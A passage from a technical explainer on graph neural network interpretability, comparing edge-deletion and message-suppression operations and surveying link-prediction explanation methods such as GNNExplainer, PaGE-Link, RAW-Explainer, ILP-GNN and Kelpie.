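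The proof goes layer by layer. Both runs start with the same node features. If the node vectors are the same at the start of a layer, the messages are too. Structural deletion combines the surviving messages using recomputed coefficients, which equal the old ones because they do not depend on the other edges. Message suppression combines the same messages using the same coefficients, plus zeros that have no effect. The node vectors are therefore the same at the end of the layer, and the argument repeats for the next one.

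GIN meets both conditions, because it adds up the messages with a coefficient of 1. A GCN breaks the condition on coefficients through its degrees, and GATv2 breaks it through attention. If a node's three attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the edge with weight 0.5 changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4, while suppressing its message leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2. Mean aggregation does not absorb zeros, since a zero message still counts towards the number of messages it divides by. (An average is also a sum with coefficients of $1/n$, as in the example with $v$. Written that way, it breaks the condition on coefficients instead.)

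Di Mauro and colleagues checked this on untrained networks. They tried every possible set of removals on a small irregular graph and recorded the largest difference between the two operations in a raw class score:

| Layer | Absorbs zeros | Coefficients independent of other edges | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | no | yes | 0.410 |
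| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |

GraphSAGE is another message-passing architecture, and it can aggregate messages with either a sum or a mean. The two versions here had the same weights, so their results differ only because of the aggregation. Those weights were random, so the sizes in the last column don't indicate how large the values would be in trained networks.

For layers that add up their messages, a formula gives the gap after the first layer:

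$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\, \psi_{uv}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all arcs, $U$ is the set of removed arcs, and $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$ before it is multiplied by the coefficient. In the example with $v$, the gap is $(1 - 1/3) \times 6 = 4$, the difference between 6 and 2. The gap comes entirely from the remaining messages, because both operations exclude the removed ones. A larger shift in the coefficients need not produce a larger gap, because remaining messages with opposite signs can cancel.

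### Testing rankings under both operations

A common way to test a ranking is to remove its top edges and measure how far the output falls. The choice between the two operations therefore arises both when a method builds the ranking and when someone tests it. Di Mauro and colleagues varied the operation at both stages. They trained GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks to classify whole graphs from nine datasets (four synthetic, four of molecules and one from Reddit). For each of 22 combinations of dataset and architecture, they trained 40 networks, with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers.

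The rankings came from two versions of Integrated Gradients, which gradually open a gate on each arc. In the structural version, the gate acts before the network computes degrees or attention weights, so closing it also changes the coefficients of other arcs. In the message version, the gate multiplies the message after those values are computed. Each ranking was tested by removing its top 10% of arcs, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, once by structural deletion and once by message suppression. The ranking's score was the area under the curve of the drop in output, so a larger area means that the removed arcs had supported the output more.

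In the nine GIN combinations, the two operations agreed to within 0.00001 on the raw class score, as the proof predicts. The networks for one molecular dataset, Tox21, gave almost the same answer for every molecule, so Di Mauro and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. That left eight combinations with GCN and three with GATv2. Five of the 11 show the range of results:

| Dataset and network | Lead of the structural ranking under structural deletion | Lead of the message ranking under message suppression | Sum |
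|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

In nine of the 11 combinations both leads were positive, so each ranking did better under the operation used to build it. The sum of the two leads measures the interaction between building and testing. It was positive in ten combinations, for all ten seeds in each. In Synth-Dist, the message ranking did better under both operations, but by much more under its own. In BA-2Motifs, the interaction was positive with two layers and negative with three, four and five, and its average could be zero.

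As expected, a ranking does well on the operation it was designed to measure. The result matters more when comparing explanation methods. If one method builds its rankings with message suppression and another with structural deletion, a test that deletes edges can favour the structural method even when both are equally good at their own task.

The experiments covered only graph classification, and all three GATv2 combinations used molecules. But the proof holds for any output that a network computes from its final node vectors, including the class of a single node or the score of a link. In a GIN encoder with sum aggregation, the two operations would therefore give the same drivers of a predicted link. In a GCN encoder they could give different ones, but these experiments don't show how often.

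Di Mauro and colleagues also tested GNNExplainer, the mask-learning method. Its implementation in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph networks, applies the mask to messages after the network has computed their coefficients, so it builds its rankings with message suppression. They tested each of these rankings under both operations, and the two scores clearly differed in seven of the 11 combinations. Message suppression gave the larger area in five of these, and structural deletion did in the other two. They also built a structural version of the mask, but each version did better under its own operation in only four combinations. These results are weaker evidence than those for Integrated Gradients, because restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave a very different ranking, and training it for up to 1,600 steps did not reliably fix this.

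### Which operation to use

Structural deletion shows what the model would output if nobody had recorded the connection, which suits an analyst who suspects a data error, such as a false citation. Message suppression shows how much the output depends on what an edge transmits when the coefficients of the other messages are held fixed, which suits someone tracing how information moves through the network. Di Mauro and colleagues do not call either operation correct. Both can create conditions that did not occur in training, since structural deletion can produce a chemically impossible molecule and message suppression can produce internal values that no intact graph would.

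*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) gives an early argument for changing messages rather than removing edges. A network trained on graphs where every node has many neighbours may become unstable when a node has only a few, so some edges may be needed only for normalization. The paper's method, GraphMask, keeps such edges but replaces their messages with a learned baseline vector. This avoids assuming that a zero message is neutral, but the effect of an edge then depends on the learned baseline.

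*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) also masks messages, in networks that detect anomalies in changing graphs, and computes the degrees on the unmasked graph. The stated advantage is that the network exactly reproduces its original output when every mask is 1, but degrees computed with the masks would also have their original values in that case. The choice matters only when some masks are below 1, and then it is the same choice between suppressing messages and deleting edges.

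### Which output to measure

Besides the raw score of the predicted class (the logit) and its probability, which can rank the same facts differently, Di Mauro and colleagues measured the margin of that class over the others. With $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$, the margin is

$$z_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

With two classes, the margin is the difference between their logits. If removing an edge lowers both logits by 1, the logit of the predicted class falls by 1, but the margin and the probability stay the same because the edge raised both logits equally. The margin is the better measure for an analyst who wants to know why the model chose one class over another.

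The logit is convenient for methods that divide an output into contributions. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit because the contributions its method computes add up to the model's output, and logits are a natural scale for adding.

The choice of output changed some of the results for Integrated Gradients. Each ranking did better under its own operation in nine of the 11 combinations on the logit, eight on the margin and nine on the probability, though not the same nine as on the logit. In BA-2Motifs, the interaction was −0.54 on the margin and +0.04 on the probability. The probability is the logistic function of the margin, so the two move in the same direction for any single removal. Their averages can have opposite signs because a large change in the margin barely moves a probability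 that is already close to 0 or 1.

Whichever output the analyst uses, they should measure it for the class that the model predicted on the intact graph. If removing an edge changes the predicted class and the analyst measures the new class's score, the difference is between the scores of two different classes.

### One direction or the whole edge

Message passing treats an undirected edge as two arcs, one in each direction, and an analyst can remove them separately or together. Call the nodes in the earlier two-node example $u$ and $v$, and give each arc its own weight. The output for $v$ is then

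$$1 + 2\omega_{uv} + \omega_{uv}\,\omega_{vu}$$

where $\omega_{uv}$ is the weight of the arc from $u$ to $v$ and $\omega_{vu}$ the weight of the arc back. With both weights at 1, the output is 4. Removing the arc into $v$ lowers it by 3, and removing the arc out of $v$ lowers it by 1, because $v$ no longer gets its own value back through $u$. But removing the whole edge lowers it by 3, not by 4. The return trip needs both arcs, so the separate removals count it twice. Integrated Gradients gives the two arcs 2.5 and 0.5, which do add up to 3.

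A false friendship or citation is wrong in both directions, so the whole edge is usually the right unit to remove when the question is about the data. Removing whole edges also gave Di Mauro and colleagues more consistent results. When they summed the scores of the two arcs and removed both together, each ranking did better under its own operation in all 11 combinations. The exception among single arcs was in BA-2Motifs, where the interaction changed from −0.26 to +0.33 with whole edges, so that exception may have come from cutting edges in only one direction.

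An arc can also be removed from just one layer. In the example with $u$ and $v$, removing the arc into $v$ from only the first layer lowers the output by 1, and removing it from only the second lowers it by 2. *FlowX* (2022) aims to score message flows, which are single routes through all the layers. It can't remove one flow by itself, so it removes an arc from one layer, which cuts every flow that uses the arc there, and divides the effect among those flows. Removing arcs from single layers helps to trace a computation, but no record in the data corresponds to an arc in one layer.

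### Ways to remove a node

An analyst can remove a node's features, its edges, or both. This choice matters in the four-node example from earlier, where $a$ and $b$ send messages to $v$, $c$ sends messages to $a$ and $b$, and the output for $v$ is 12. The average feature over all four nodes is 1.5.

| Node | Feature | Drop when deleted | Drop when the feature becomes 0 | Drop when the feature becomes 1.5 |
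|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| $b$ | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| $c$ | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Deleting a node shows what the model would output if the node and its edges were missing from the graph, so the score of $b$ includes the value it relays from $c$. Setting the feature to zero leaves the relay in place and measures only what the feature adds compared with a value of zero. Replacing the feature with the average measures the effect of the node's difference from the average. A node with average features would therefore get a score of zero, even if deleting it would sharply lower the output. The feature of $a$ is below average, so replacing it raises the output.

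Muschalik and colleagues use the average and keep all the edges. They chose not to delete nodes because networks trained on particular kinds of graphs, such as molecules, perform poorly on isolated pieces of those graphs. Their scores therefore measure the contribution of each atom's features but not the effect of the atom's presence.

*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) cuts all of the node's edges instead. For a prediction about another node, this is equivalent to deleting the node. For a prediction about the whole graph it may not be, because the isolated node's vector can still enter the final sum over nodes. Cutting edges also causes a problem for methods that remove many nodes at once to see what the remaining ones contribute. If only a node three steps away remains, its messages can't reach the target, so it seems to have no influence. *GraphSVX* therefore restores a shortest path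 between the two.

The replacement value matters as well. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) replaced the features of different sets of atoms in small molecules and measured how much a network's output varied. The standard deviation of the output was 0.20 when they used the average as the replacement, 0.24 with zeros, and 6.45 with ones. Most of the variation with ones must come from the unusual replacement, so a ranking based on it would carry little information about the original atoms. They describe their Shapley values as robust to the choice of replacement, but they tested only how closely their fast approximation matches the exact values for each replacement, not whether different replacements rank the atoms in the same order.

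Even an average can be unrealistic. If a feature records whether an atom is carbon or oxygen, its average describes an atom that is partly both. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that only one way of removing a feature is consistent with the rules of probability: averaging the model's output over the values the feature could plausibly have, given the remaining features. For a paper in a citation network, this would mean running the model with the features of many papers that could have had the same neighbours. The method requires estimating which features occur together, which Muschalik and colleagues consider infeasible when there are many features, so most methods use a fixed replacement.

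## How are the drivers of a predicted link found in a graph neural network?

The removal loop that ranks the influencers of a node also finds the drivers of a predicted link, using the link's score as the output. The link case differs from the node case in where the candidates come from and in how the decoder turns a changed vector into a changed score.

A predicted link has two endpoints, each with its own receptive field, so one-by-one removal takes about twice as many passes as it does for a single node. The doubling is a much bigger problem for methods that search over sets of edges. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *PaGE-Link* (2023), going from $m$ edges to $2m$ multiplies the number of possible subgraphs by $2^m$, which is about a million for $m = 20$.

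With an inner-product decoder, removing a fact changes the raw score by

$$\Delta(z_i^\top z_j) = \Delta z_i^\top z_j + z_i^\top \Delta z_j + \Delta z_i^\top \Delta z_j$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the vector of node $i$. If the fact lies only in the receptive field of $i$, the last two terms are zero, and the effect depends on whether the removal moves $z_i$ towards $z_j$ or away from it. Some facts lie in both fields. With two layers, an edge between $i$ and a neighbour that it shares with $j$ affects $z_j$ as well, because a message can travel from $i$ through the shared neighbour to $j$.

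In the toy graph from earlier, $a$ has edges to $x$, $y$ and $z$, and $b$ has none. Removing $a$–$x$ changes the vector of $a$ from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.75, 1.25)$, which lowers its inner product with $b$ by 0.25. For a link between $a$ and a node with the vector $(0, 1)$, the same removal would raise the inner product by 0.25. Since $a$–$x$ is a driver for one link of $a$ and against another, an analyst needs a separate ranking for every pair of nodes.

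### Keeping the predicted link out of the graph

Researchers often train and test a model on links they already know. If such a link stays in the graph while the model scores it, it carries messages between the two nodes it connects and makes their vectors more similar. A link that nobody has recorded has no such effect when the model predicts it, because it is not in the graph.

Adding $a$–$b$ to the toy graph makes $b$ a neighbour of $a$ and $a$ a neighbour of $b$. The vector of $a$ becomes $(1.125, 0.875)$, that of $b$ becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the cosine between them rises from 0.71 to 0.94. The ranking changes too. In this table, a positive number means that removing the edge lowers the cosine:

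| Edge removed | Effect when $a$–$b$ is not in the graph | Effect when $a$–$b$ is in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| $a$–$b$ | – | 0.24 |
| $a$–$x$ | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| $a$–$y$ | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| $a$–$z$ | 0 | −0.01 |

The top driver is now the link itself, which is useless as an explanation. The effects of $x$ and $y$ shrink to a third or less, and $z$, which had no effect, becomes a weak driver against the link.

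Leakage also harms training. If the target link is always in the graph during training, the model can learn to rely on it, but that link is missing when the model has to predict a new one. *FakeEdge* (2022) addresses this mismatch, which is a form of dataset shift. The remedy is to remove the target link from message passing, both when the model trains on that link and when someone explains it. This means removing both arcs in an undirected graph, and also removing the inverse triple in a knowledge graph where researchers have added inverses.

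Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting only one type of edge and passing messages only along the other types. Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025), in *RAW-Explainer*, explain a model that can remove every direct edge between the two entities of a query to prevent shortcut predictions. They use this option for one knowledge graph, FB15k-237, but not for another, WN18RR.

### ExplaiNE: the gradient of a link's probability

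*ExplaiNE* (Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie, 2019) uses a gradient instead of removing facts one by one. It was designed for network embeddings, which have no message passing. Training picks one vector per node to maximize an objective $\mathcal{L}(A, X)$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $X$ holds the vectors. A function $g_{ij}$ then turns the vectors into a probability for the link $i$–$j$.

In such a model, deleting an edge means fitting the vectors again. That is slow, and the new fit may settle in a very different solution, so a link's probability can change erratically. ExplaiNE therefore asks what would happen if an edge became very slightly weaker. At the best fit $X^*$, the gradient of the objective, $F = \nabla_X \mathcal{L}$, is zero. If the weight $a_{kl}$ of an edge changes a little, the vectors have to move so that $F$ stays zero, and this condition determines how far they move:

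$$\frac{\partial X^*}{\partial a_{kl}} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{kl}}$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the objective with respect to the vectors. The chain rule then gives the effect on the link:

$$\frac{\partial g_{ij}}{\partial a_{kl}} = -\big(\nabla_X g_{ij}\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{kl}}$$

From right to left, the factors are how the edge pulls on the vectors, how that pull moves them, and how their movement changes the probability.

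The exact version solves a system with one unknown for every entry of every node's vector. For 1,000 nodes with 128 entries each, that makes 128,000 unknowns, and the computation grows with the cube of this number. Kang and colleagues make it practical by scoring only the edges that touch $i$ and letting only the vector of $i$ change. This leaves 128 unknowns and reduces the computation by a factor of a billion. They justify the restriction with experiments in which the best explanation for a predicted link of $i$ tended to be an edge that touches $i$.

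For one embedding method, Conditional Network Embedding, the result has a simple geometric meaning. Apart from the Hessian, the score of an edge $i$–$k$ is proportional to

$$(x_i - x_j)^\top (x_i - x_k)$$

If $i$ is at the origin and $j$ is at $(2, 0)$, a neighbour at $(1, 0)$ scores 2, one at $(-1, 0)$ scores −2, and one at $(0, 1)$ scores 0. The best drivers for the link are the neighbours that lie far in the direction of $j$. Kang and colleagues show this on a well-known karate club network with 34 members and 78 friendships. For a predicted friendship between members 33 and 24, the method marks some friends of member 33 as pulling that member towards 24 and others as pulling away.

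The output is a list of edges at one end of the link, each with a signed score. The exact version can also score absent edges, while the practical version leaves out drivers further away. Because the scores are gradients, they may differ from the effect of fully deleting an edge. ExplaiNE is closer to leave-one-out retraining than to fixed-model removal because the vectors readjust. The fixed-model counterpart for a graph neural network is the edge gradient described earlier, taken of the link score.

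### GNNExplainer: a learned mask

GNNExplainer looks for a small set of edges that is enough for the prediction. Researchers designed it for nodes and whole graphs, but it also works for links if the program runs the decoder as well as the encoder. The steps for a link $i$–$j$ are:

1. Collect the edges in the receptive fields of $i$ and $j$, and give each one an adjustable number $M_e$.
2. Turn each number into a weight between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$, and multiply the edge's message by it.
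3. Run the model and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeat.
5. Rank the edges by their final weights.

The loss, in the form that Zhang and colleagues give for links, is

$$-\log P\big(\text{link } i\text{–}j \mid G \text{ with edge weights } \sigma(M)\big) + \text{penalties}$$

The penalties keep the mask small and push its weights towards 0 or 1. A second mask can cover the node features in the same way.

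We can work out the best mask for the toy graph by hand. Suppose the encoder always divides the sum of the neighbours' messages by three, as it does under message suppression. If the mask keeps only $a$–$x$, the vector of $a$ is $(0.83, 0.5)$ and its cosine with $b$ is 0.86. No other mask scores higher, with or without a mild penalty on size. The table compares this mask with the other methods.

| Edge | Structural deletion | Message suppression | Edge gradient | Integrated Gradients | Best mask |
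|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$–$x$ | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1 |
| $a$–$y$ | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0 |
| $a$–$z$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every method except the mask gives $a$–$y$ a negative score. The mask gives it the same 0 as the neutral edge $a$–$z$, as in the earlier experiment with red and blue nodes. Borile and colleagues likewise found that on this graph Integrated Gradients recovered both signs, while GNNExplainer returned only the positive part.

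The best mask also raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.86, so the masked graph supports the link more strongly than the full graph. This is because the loss rewards a high probability for the link rather than one close to the original. An analyst who reads the mask as the model's reasons would therefore see only the drivers that favor the link. The drivers against it matter most when a prediction is borderline, because the two sides nearly balance. The analyst can find them by removing the edges with low weights one at a time, but this requires much of the computation that the mask was meant to save.

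GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every link, and the time this takes grows with the number of edges in the two fields times the number of training steps. PGExplainer, a related method, avoids this by training a small network that computes the weight of any edge from the node vectors. After training, it needs only one quick calculation for each new link. *Explaining Link Prediction in Graph Neural Networks* (Fu, 2024) extends Zorro, a greedy search, from nodes to links. Its masks are binary, so they select nodes and features without ranking the ones they select.

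### PaGE-Link: paths between the two ends

The edges with the highest mask weights may not connect to each other or to either end of the link. Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation of a link should show how its two ends are connected, so PaGE-Link returns paths between them. It works on graphs with several types of edges and nodes, such as users, items and attributes.

They want the paths to be short and to avoid nodes with many edges. In one of their examples, a shop recommends vanilla ice cream to someone who bought vanilla cookies. A path through the attribute "vanilla" is informative, but one through "grocery" explains little because it connects to so many products.

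PaGE-Link first takes the receptive fields of the link's two end nodes and prunes them by repeatedly deleting nodes with fewer than $k$ edges, except the two end nodes. With $k = 2$, this removes dead ends, which can't be part of a path between the two nodes. Higher values remove more, but not always much. In a random graph where nodes have seven edges on average, pruning with $k = 5$ keeps about 69% of the nodes and edges.

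The method then learns a mask on the remaining edges, using GNNExplainer's loss plus a term that favours paths. At each training step, it scores every edge $e$ that leads to a node $v$:

$$\mathrm{Score}(e) = \log \sigma(M_e) - \log D_v$$

$D_v$ is the number of edges of $v$. The score of a path is the sum of the scores of its edges. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the five best paths. The extra term raises the mask weights on those paths and lowers the others. When training ends, one more search gives the final paths, up to a maximum number of edges.

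The penalty for well-connected nodes can be large. Suppose "grocery" has 1,000 edges, "vanilla" has 10, and two paths differ only in which attribute they go through. The path through "grocery" ranks higher only if the product of its mask weights is more than 100 times larger. If the trained model relies on "grocery", PaGE-Link could still report "vanilla". So the penalty makes explanations easier to understand, but they may be less true to the model.

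PaGE-Link also omits drivers that lie on no path between the two ends. In the toy graph, $b$ has no edges, so no path leads from $a$ to $b$. Pruning with $k = 2$ would delete $x$, $y$ and $z$, and PaGE-Link would return nothing, even though $a$–$x$ is a driver. Zhang and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because they explain only links that the model predicts as present, and the ends of those links usually have many paths between them. Even when there are many paths, edges that lie on none of them can affect the score.

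Zhang and colleagues tested the method on links with known reasons. They added "likes" edges to a citation network between authors and papers connected by a short path through nodes of limited degree. They also generated a network of users, items and attributes, with "likes" edges made by the same rule. They trained a model to predict the "likes" edges and used the AUC to measure how well each method's mask separated the edges on the paths used to create them from the rest.

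| Method | Citation network | Users and items |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.829 | 0.608 |
| PGExplainer | 0.586 | 0.578 |
| PaGE-Link | 0.928 | 0.954 |

The test favours PaGE-Link because the correct answers are short paths through nodes of limited degree, which is exactly what PaGE-Link searches for. The test also compares the masks with the rule that created the links, but the trained model may not have learned that rule.

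Zhang and colleagues also showed people the three methods' explanations for 100 predicted links, without naming the methods, and asked which best explained why the model made the prediction. Respondents chose PaGE-Link in 78.79% of 340 answers. In one easy-to-follow example, the model recommends a paper to Vipin Kumar, and PaGE-Link's path runs through an earlier paper he wrote with Shashi Shekhar, an author of the recommended one. Because the respondents couldn't check what the model used, their answers show that people find paths more convincing but don't establish that the paths are more accurate.

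### RAW-Explainer: connected subgraphs

Searching for paths in a large knowledge graph is slow, so Kubo and colleagues use random walks to keep the selected edges together. They mainly explain the predictions of NBFNet, a network that answers a query such as (France, located in, ?) by learning how to combine the paths that start at France.

RAW-Explainer trains a small network that gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1. The network takes five vectors as input, which represent the edge's two entities, the edge's relation, the query's entity and the query's relation. Once trained, it can explain new queries without further optimization, as PGExplainer can.

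The training loss has a prediction part and a connectivity part, besides the usual penalties on the mask. The prediction part rewards masks under which a model still gives the correct answer. For the connectivity part, a random walker starts from the query entity or one of the top predicted answers, is more likely to follow edges with high weights, and occasionally jumps back to one of those starting points. This part rewards high weights on edges between the entities the walker visits most and penalizes high weights elsewhere. The output is a subgraph with a chosen maximum number of edges.

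NBFNet trained on hundreds of thousands of edges, so it may fail on a graph of only 25, even if they are the right ones. Kubo and colleagues therefore train a second network, the evaluator, on graphs with many edges missing, especially edges far from the query. The mask learner gets its feedback from this evaluator, which makes training more stable. However, the weights then reflect the edges the evaluator depends on, and NBFNet may depend on others.

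RAW-Explainer also looks for evidence for the correct answer, even when NBFNet gave a different one, so it can't explain NBFNet's mistakes. Kubo and colleagues made this choice deliberately, and they also describe objectives based on the model's own prediction.

The main test of RAW-Explainer measured how highly NBFNet ranked the correct answer when given only the selected edges, with between 25 and 1,000 edges selected. RAW-Explainer had the best mean reciprocal rank for most numbers of edges on all four knowledge graphs. On FB15k-237, which is dense, PGExplainer did better with 25 and 50 edges, the sizes a person could read. A random walk from the query, with no learning, matched or beat several learned methods on two of the graphs. This suggests that much of the score comes from choosing connected edges near the query.

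RAW-Explainer's subgraphs do hold together better. On WN18RR, its explanations with 1,000 edges had 1.39 separate pieces on average, compared with 8.66 for PGExplainer. With 25 edges the difference was small, at 1.39 and 1.49. The methods also differ a great deal in speed. These are the minutes each one took to explain a whole test set:

| Method | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 6 | 48 |
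| RAW-Explainer | 17 | 128 |
| GNNExplainer | 109 | 1,663 |
| PaGE-Link | 172 | 940 |
| Power-Link | 166 | 9,577 |

Power-Link, another path method, took almost a week on the 20,466 test triples of FB15k-237, while RAW-Explainer took about 0.4 seconds per triple. The times exclude the training that PGExplainer and RAW-Explainer need beforehand, so GNNExplainer or one-by-one removal could still be faster overall for a single prediction.

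A subgraph that is enough for a prediction may contain edges that are not drivers, because the model could make the same prediction without them by using other edges in the full graph. Removing each selected edge from the full graph would show which ones are drivers.

### The effect of a feature

PaGE-Link and RAW-Explainer select only edges, but features can be drivers too. The effect of features also depends on the decoder. In the toy graph, setting the features of $a$ to zero lowers the inner product of the vectors of $a$ and $b$ from 1 to 0.5 but leaves their cosine at 0.71, because it shortens the vector of $a$ without changing its direction.

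An analyst may also want to know how the probability of a link would change if a node's feature had a different value. Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak (2025), in *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction*, plot this as a curve. They divide the feature's range into intervals. For the nodes whose value falls in a given interval, they set the feature to the lower boundary, then to the upper one, and average the change in link probability over many possible partners. Adding up these changes from one interval to the next gives the curve. They change the feature at only one end of each link.

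Message passing complicates the procedure because nodes that change at the same time can affect each other's vectors. The exact version therefore changes one node at a time, which takes two predictions per node. The approximate version changes all the nodes in an interval together, which takes two predictions per interval. Kaczyńska and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions' curves, although the exact version was more stable on small samples.

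One of their examples is a network of 159,734 papers on artificial intelligence, where the feature is the share of a paper's authors who work for large technology companies. The curve shows how that share affects the model's citation predictions on average, so it can't rank the drivers of a particular citation. The two models for this network were fairly weak, with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.76, so the curves are a poor guide to how papers actually gain citations.

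### Models that select their own evidence

All the methods so far explain an already trained model. An alternative is to build a link predictor that has to select a few neighbours and use them in its prediction. *Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proposes one called ILP-GNN.

To score a link between $i$ and $j$, ILP-GNN compares each neighbour $c$ of $i$ with $j$:

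$$s(c, j) = \alpha\, \tilde S_{cj} + (1 - \alpha)\, \sigma(h_j^\top h_c)$$

$\tilde S_{cj}$ uses random walks to measure how close $c$ and $j$ are in the graph, and the second term measures how similar their vectors are. The experiments use $\alpha = 0.3$. The model selects $K$ neighbours of $i$, starting with any that $i$ shares with $j$ and then taking those with the highest scores. It adds a weighted average of their vectors to the vector of $i$, does the same for $j$, and passes both results to an inner-product decoder. The selected neighbours are the explanation, so explaining a prediction takes no extra computation.

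Training includes two terms that improve the selection. For a real link, the selected neighbours should give a higher probability than other neighbours chosen at random, by a margin of 0.5. For a pair without a link, the selected neighbours should have low scores.

Choosing a few neighbours did not make the model less accurate. ILP-GNN reached an AUC of 93.2% on the Cora citation network and 95.2% on Citeseer, compared with 91.6% and 92.5% for a GCN.

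But neighbours that ILP-GNN does not select can also change the score, because before the selection it computes every node's vector with a layer that collects messages from all of that node's neighbours. Only removing such a neighbour would reveal its effect. The weights are also a poor measure of relative importance. The model computes them by exponentiating scores between 0 and 1 and dividing each result by the total, so the largest weight is always less than 2.72 times the smallest. Because all the weights are positive, they don't identify neighbours that count against the link.

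Zhu and colleagues tested the selection on three artificial networks of 1,000 nodes, where they knew which neighbours had produced each link. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a method's top neighbour was one of these:

| Method | Sparse | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.6 | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| GNNExplainer | 24.5 | 27.2 | 29.9 |
| ILP-GNN | 49.7 | 81.3 | 79.1 |

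GNNExplainer did no better than chance on the sparse and medium networks. ILP-GNN did much better, but Zhu and colleagues had generated the links from neighbours that were similar to the node at the other end in features and position, and ILP-GNN chooses neighbours by the same kind of similarity. Its lead could be smaller on real networks, where links also form for other reasons. ILP-GNN also can't explain a model already in use, because the analyst would have to replace that model with ILP-GNN.

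## Would the link still be predicted if the model had never seen a given fact?

An embedding model doesn't take a graph as input, so finding the drivers of its predictions requires removing facts from the training data. Leave-one-out retraining removes one training triple at a time and retrains the model without it. The strongest drivers of a predicted triple such as (France, located in, Europe) are the training triples whose removal makes Europe fall furthest in the ranking of candidate answers.

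This takes one training run per triple, plus one for the baseline. FB15k-237, a benchmark drawn from Freebase, has 272,115 training triples, according to *eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024). Even at one minute per run, testing them all would take 189 days. But the retrained models could be reused for every prediction, since each one gives all the ranks without the triple left out of its training.

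Someone with a single prediction to explain would test only nearby triples. The average entity in FB15k-237 appears in about 37 triples, so testing each of the subject's triples takes 37 runs, and testing every set of up to four takes 74,518. The restriction to nearby triples is a heuristic. Lonardi and colleagues point out that a triple with no path to France can still affect the prediction if it uses the same relation, because training fits one vector for "located in" to all the triples that use it.

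### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Deleting several triples together can do much more than deleting any one of them, so most work in this area looks for sets. For a set $X$, the effect is

$$\Psi(X) = R_{\theta'}(s,r,o) - R_{\theta}(s,r,o)$$

where $R$ is the rank of the answer, $\theta$ denotes the original weights and $\theta'$ the weights after training without $X$. A necessary explanation should have a large effect and contain few triples, and the two aims conflict. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, deleting one triple moves the answer from rank 1 to rank 16, while deleting two moves it to rank 31. Neither explanation beats the other on both counts, so they treat both as optimal. A set of three that moved the answer only to rank 20 would lose to the pair on both counts, and an analyst could discard it. A comparison that looks only at effects therefore favors whichever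 method deletes more.

"Necessary" is a strong word here, because a set of facts can qualify even if removing it only lowers the answer from rank 1 to rank 2, as long as removing any other set doesn't lower it further.

A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of triples from which the model would still make the prediction if it trained on nothing else. Nobody can apply this definition directly, because a model trained on three triples learns no meaningful vectors. One workaround trains a graph neural network to imitate the embedding model, then relearns only the vectors near the prediction and keeps the rest frozen. But the frozen vectors came from training on the whole graph, so the result still depends on triples outside the explanation.

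Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, use a different substitute. They choose a set $C$ of other entities for which the model does not rank the same answer first, copy the subject's triples to them, and measure how far the answer rises. In the notation of Lonardi and colleagues, the effect is

$$\Psi_C(X) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \big[ R_{\theta}(c,r,o) - R_{\theta'}(c,r,o) \big]$$

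where $\theta'$ now comes from training with the copied triples added. If copying (Porco Rosso, language, Japanese) to films from other countries makes the model assign them to Japan, that triple counts as sufficient.

The substitute can only find triples that contain the subject. Suppose a graph connects Paris to Europe through Île-de-France and France. Together, the three triples on that path are a sufficient explanation of why Paris is a city in Europe, but the substitute can return only the first, (Paris, located in, Île-de-France). Adding that triple to Los Angeles would make the model predict that Los Angeles is in Europe only because the other two triples are still in the graph. So "sufficient" here means sufficient given the rest of the graph. The original experiments also used only ten target entities, fewer than 0.1% of those in FB15k-237, and an average over more entities would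 be more reliable.

### Kelpie's shortcut

Rossi and colleagues built Kelpie to find both kinds of explanation without fully retraining the model for every candidate. Lonardi and colleagues describe Kelpie in three parts.

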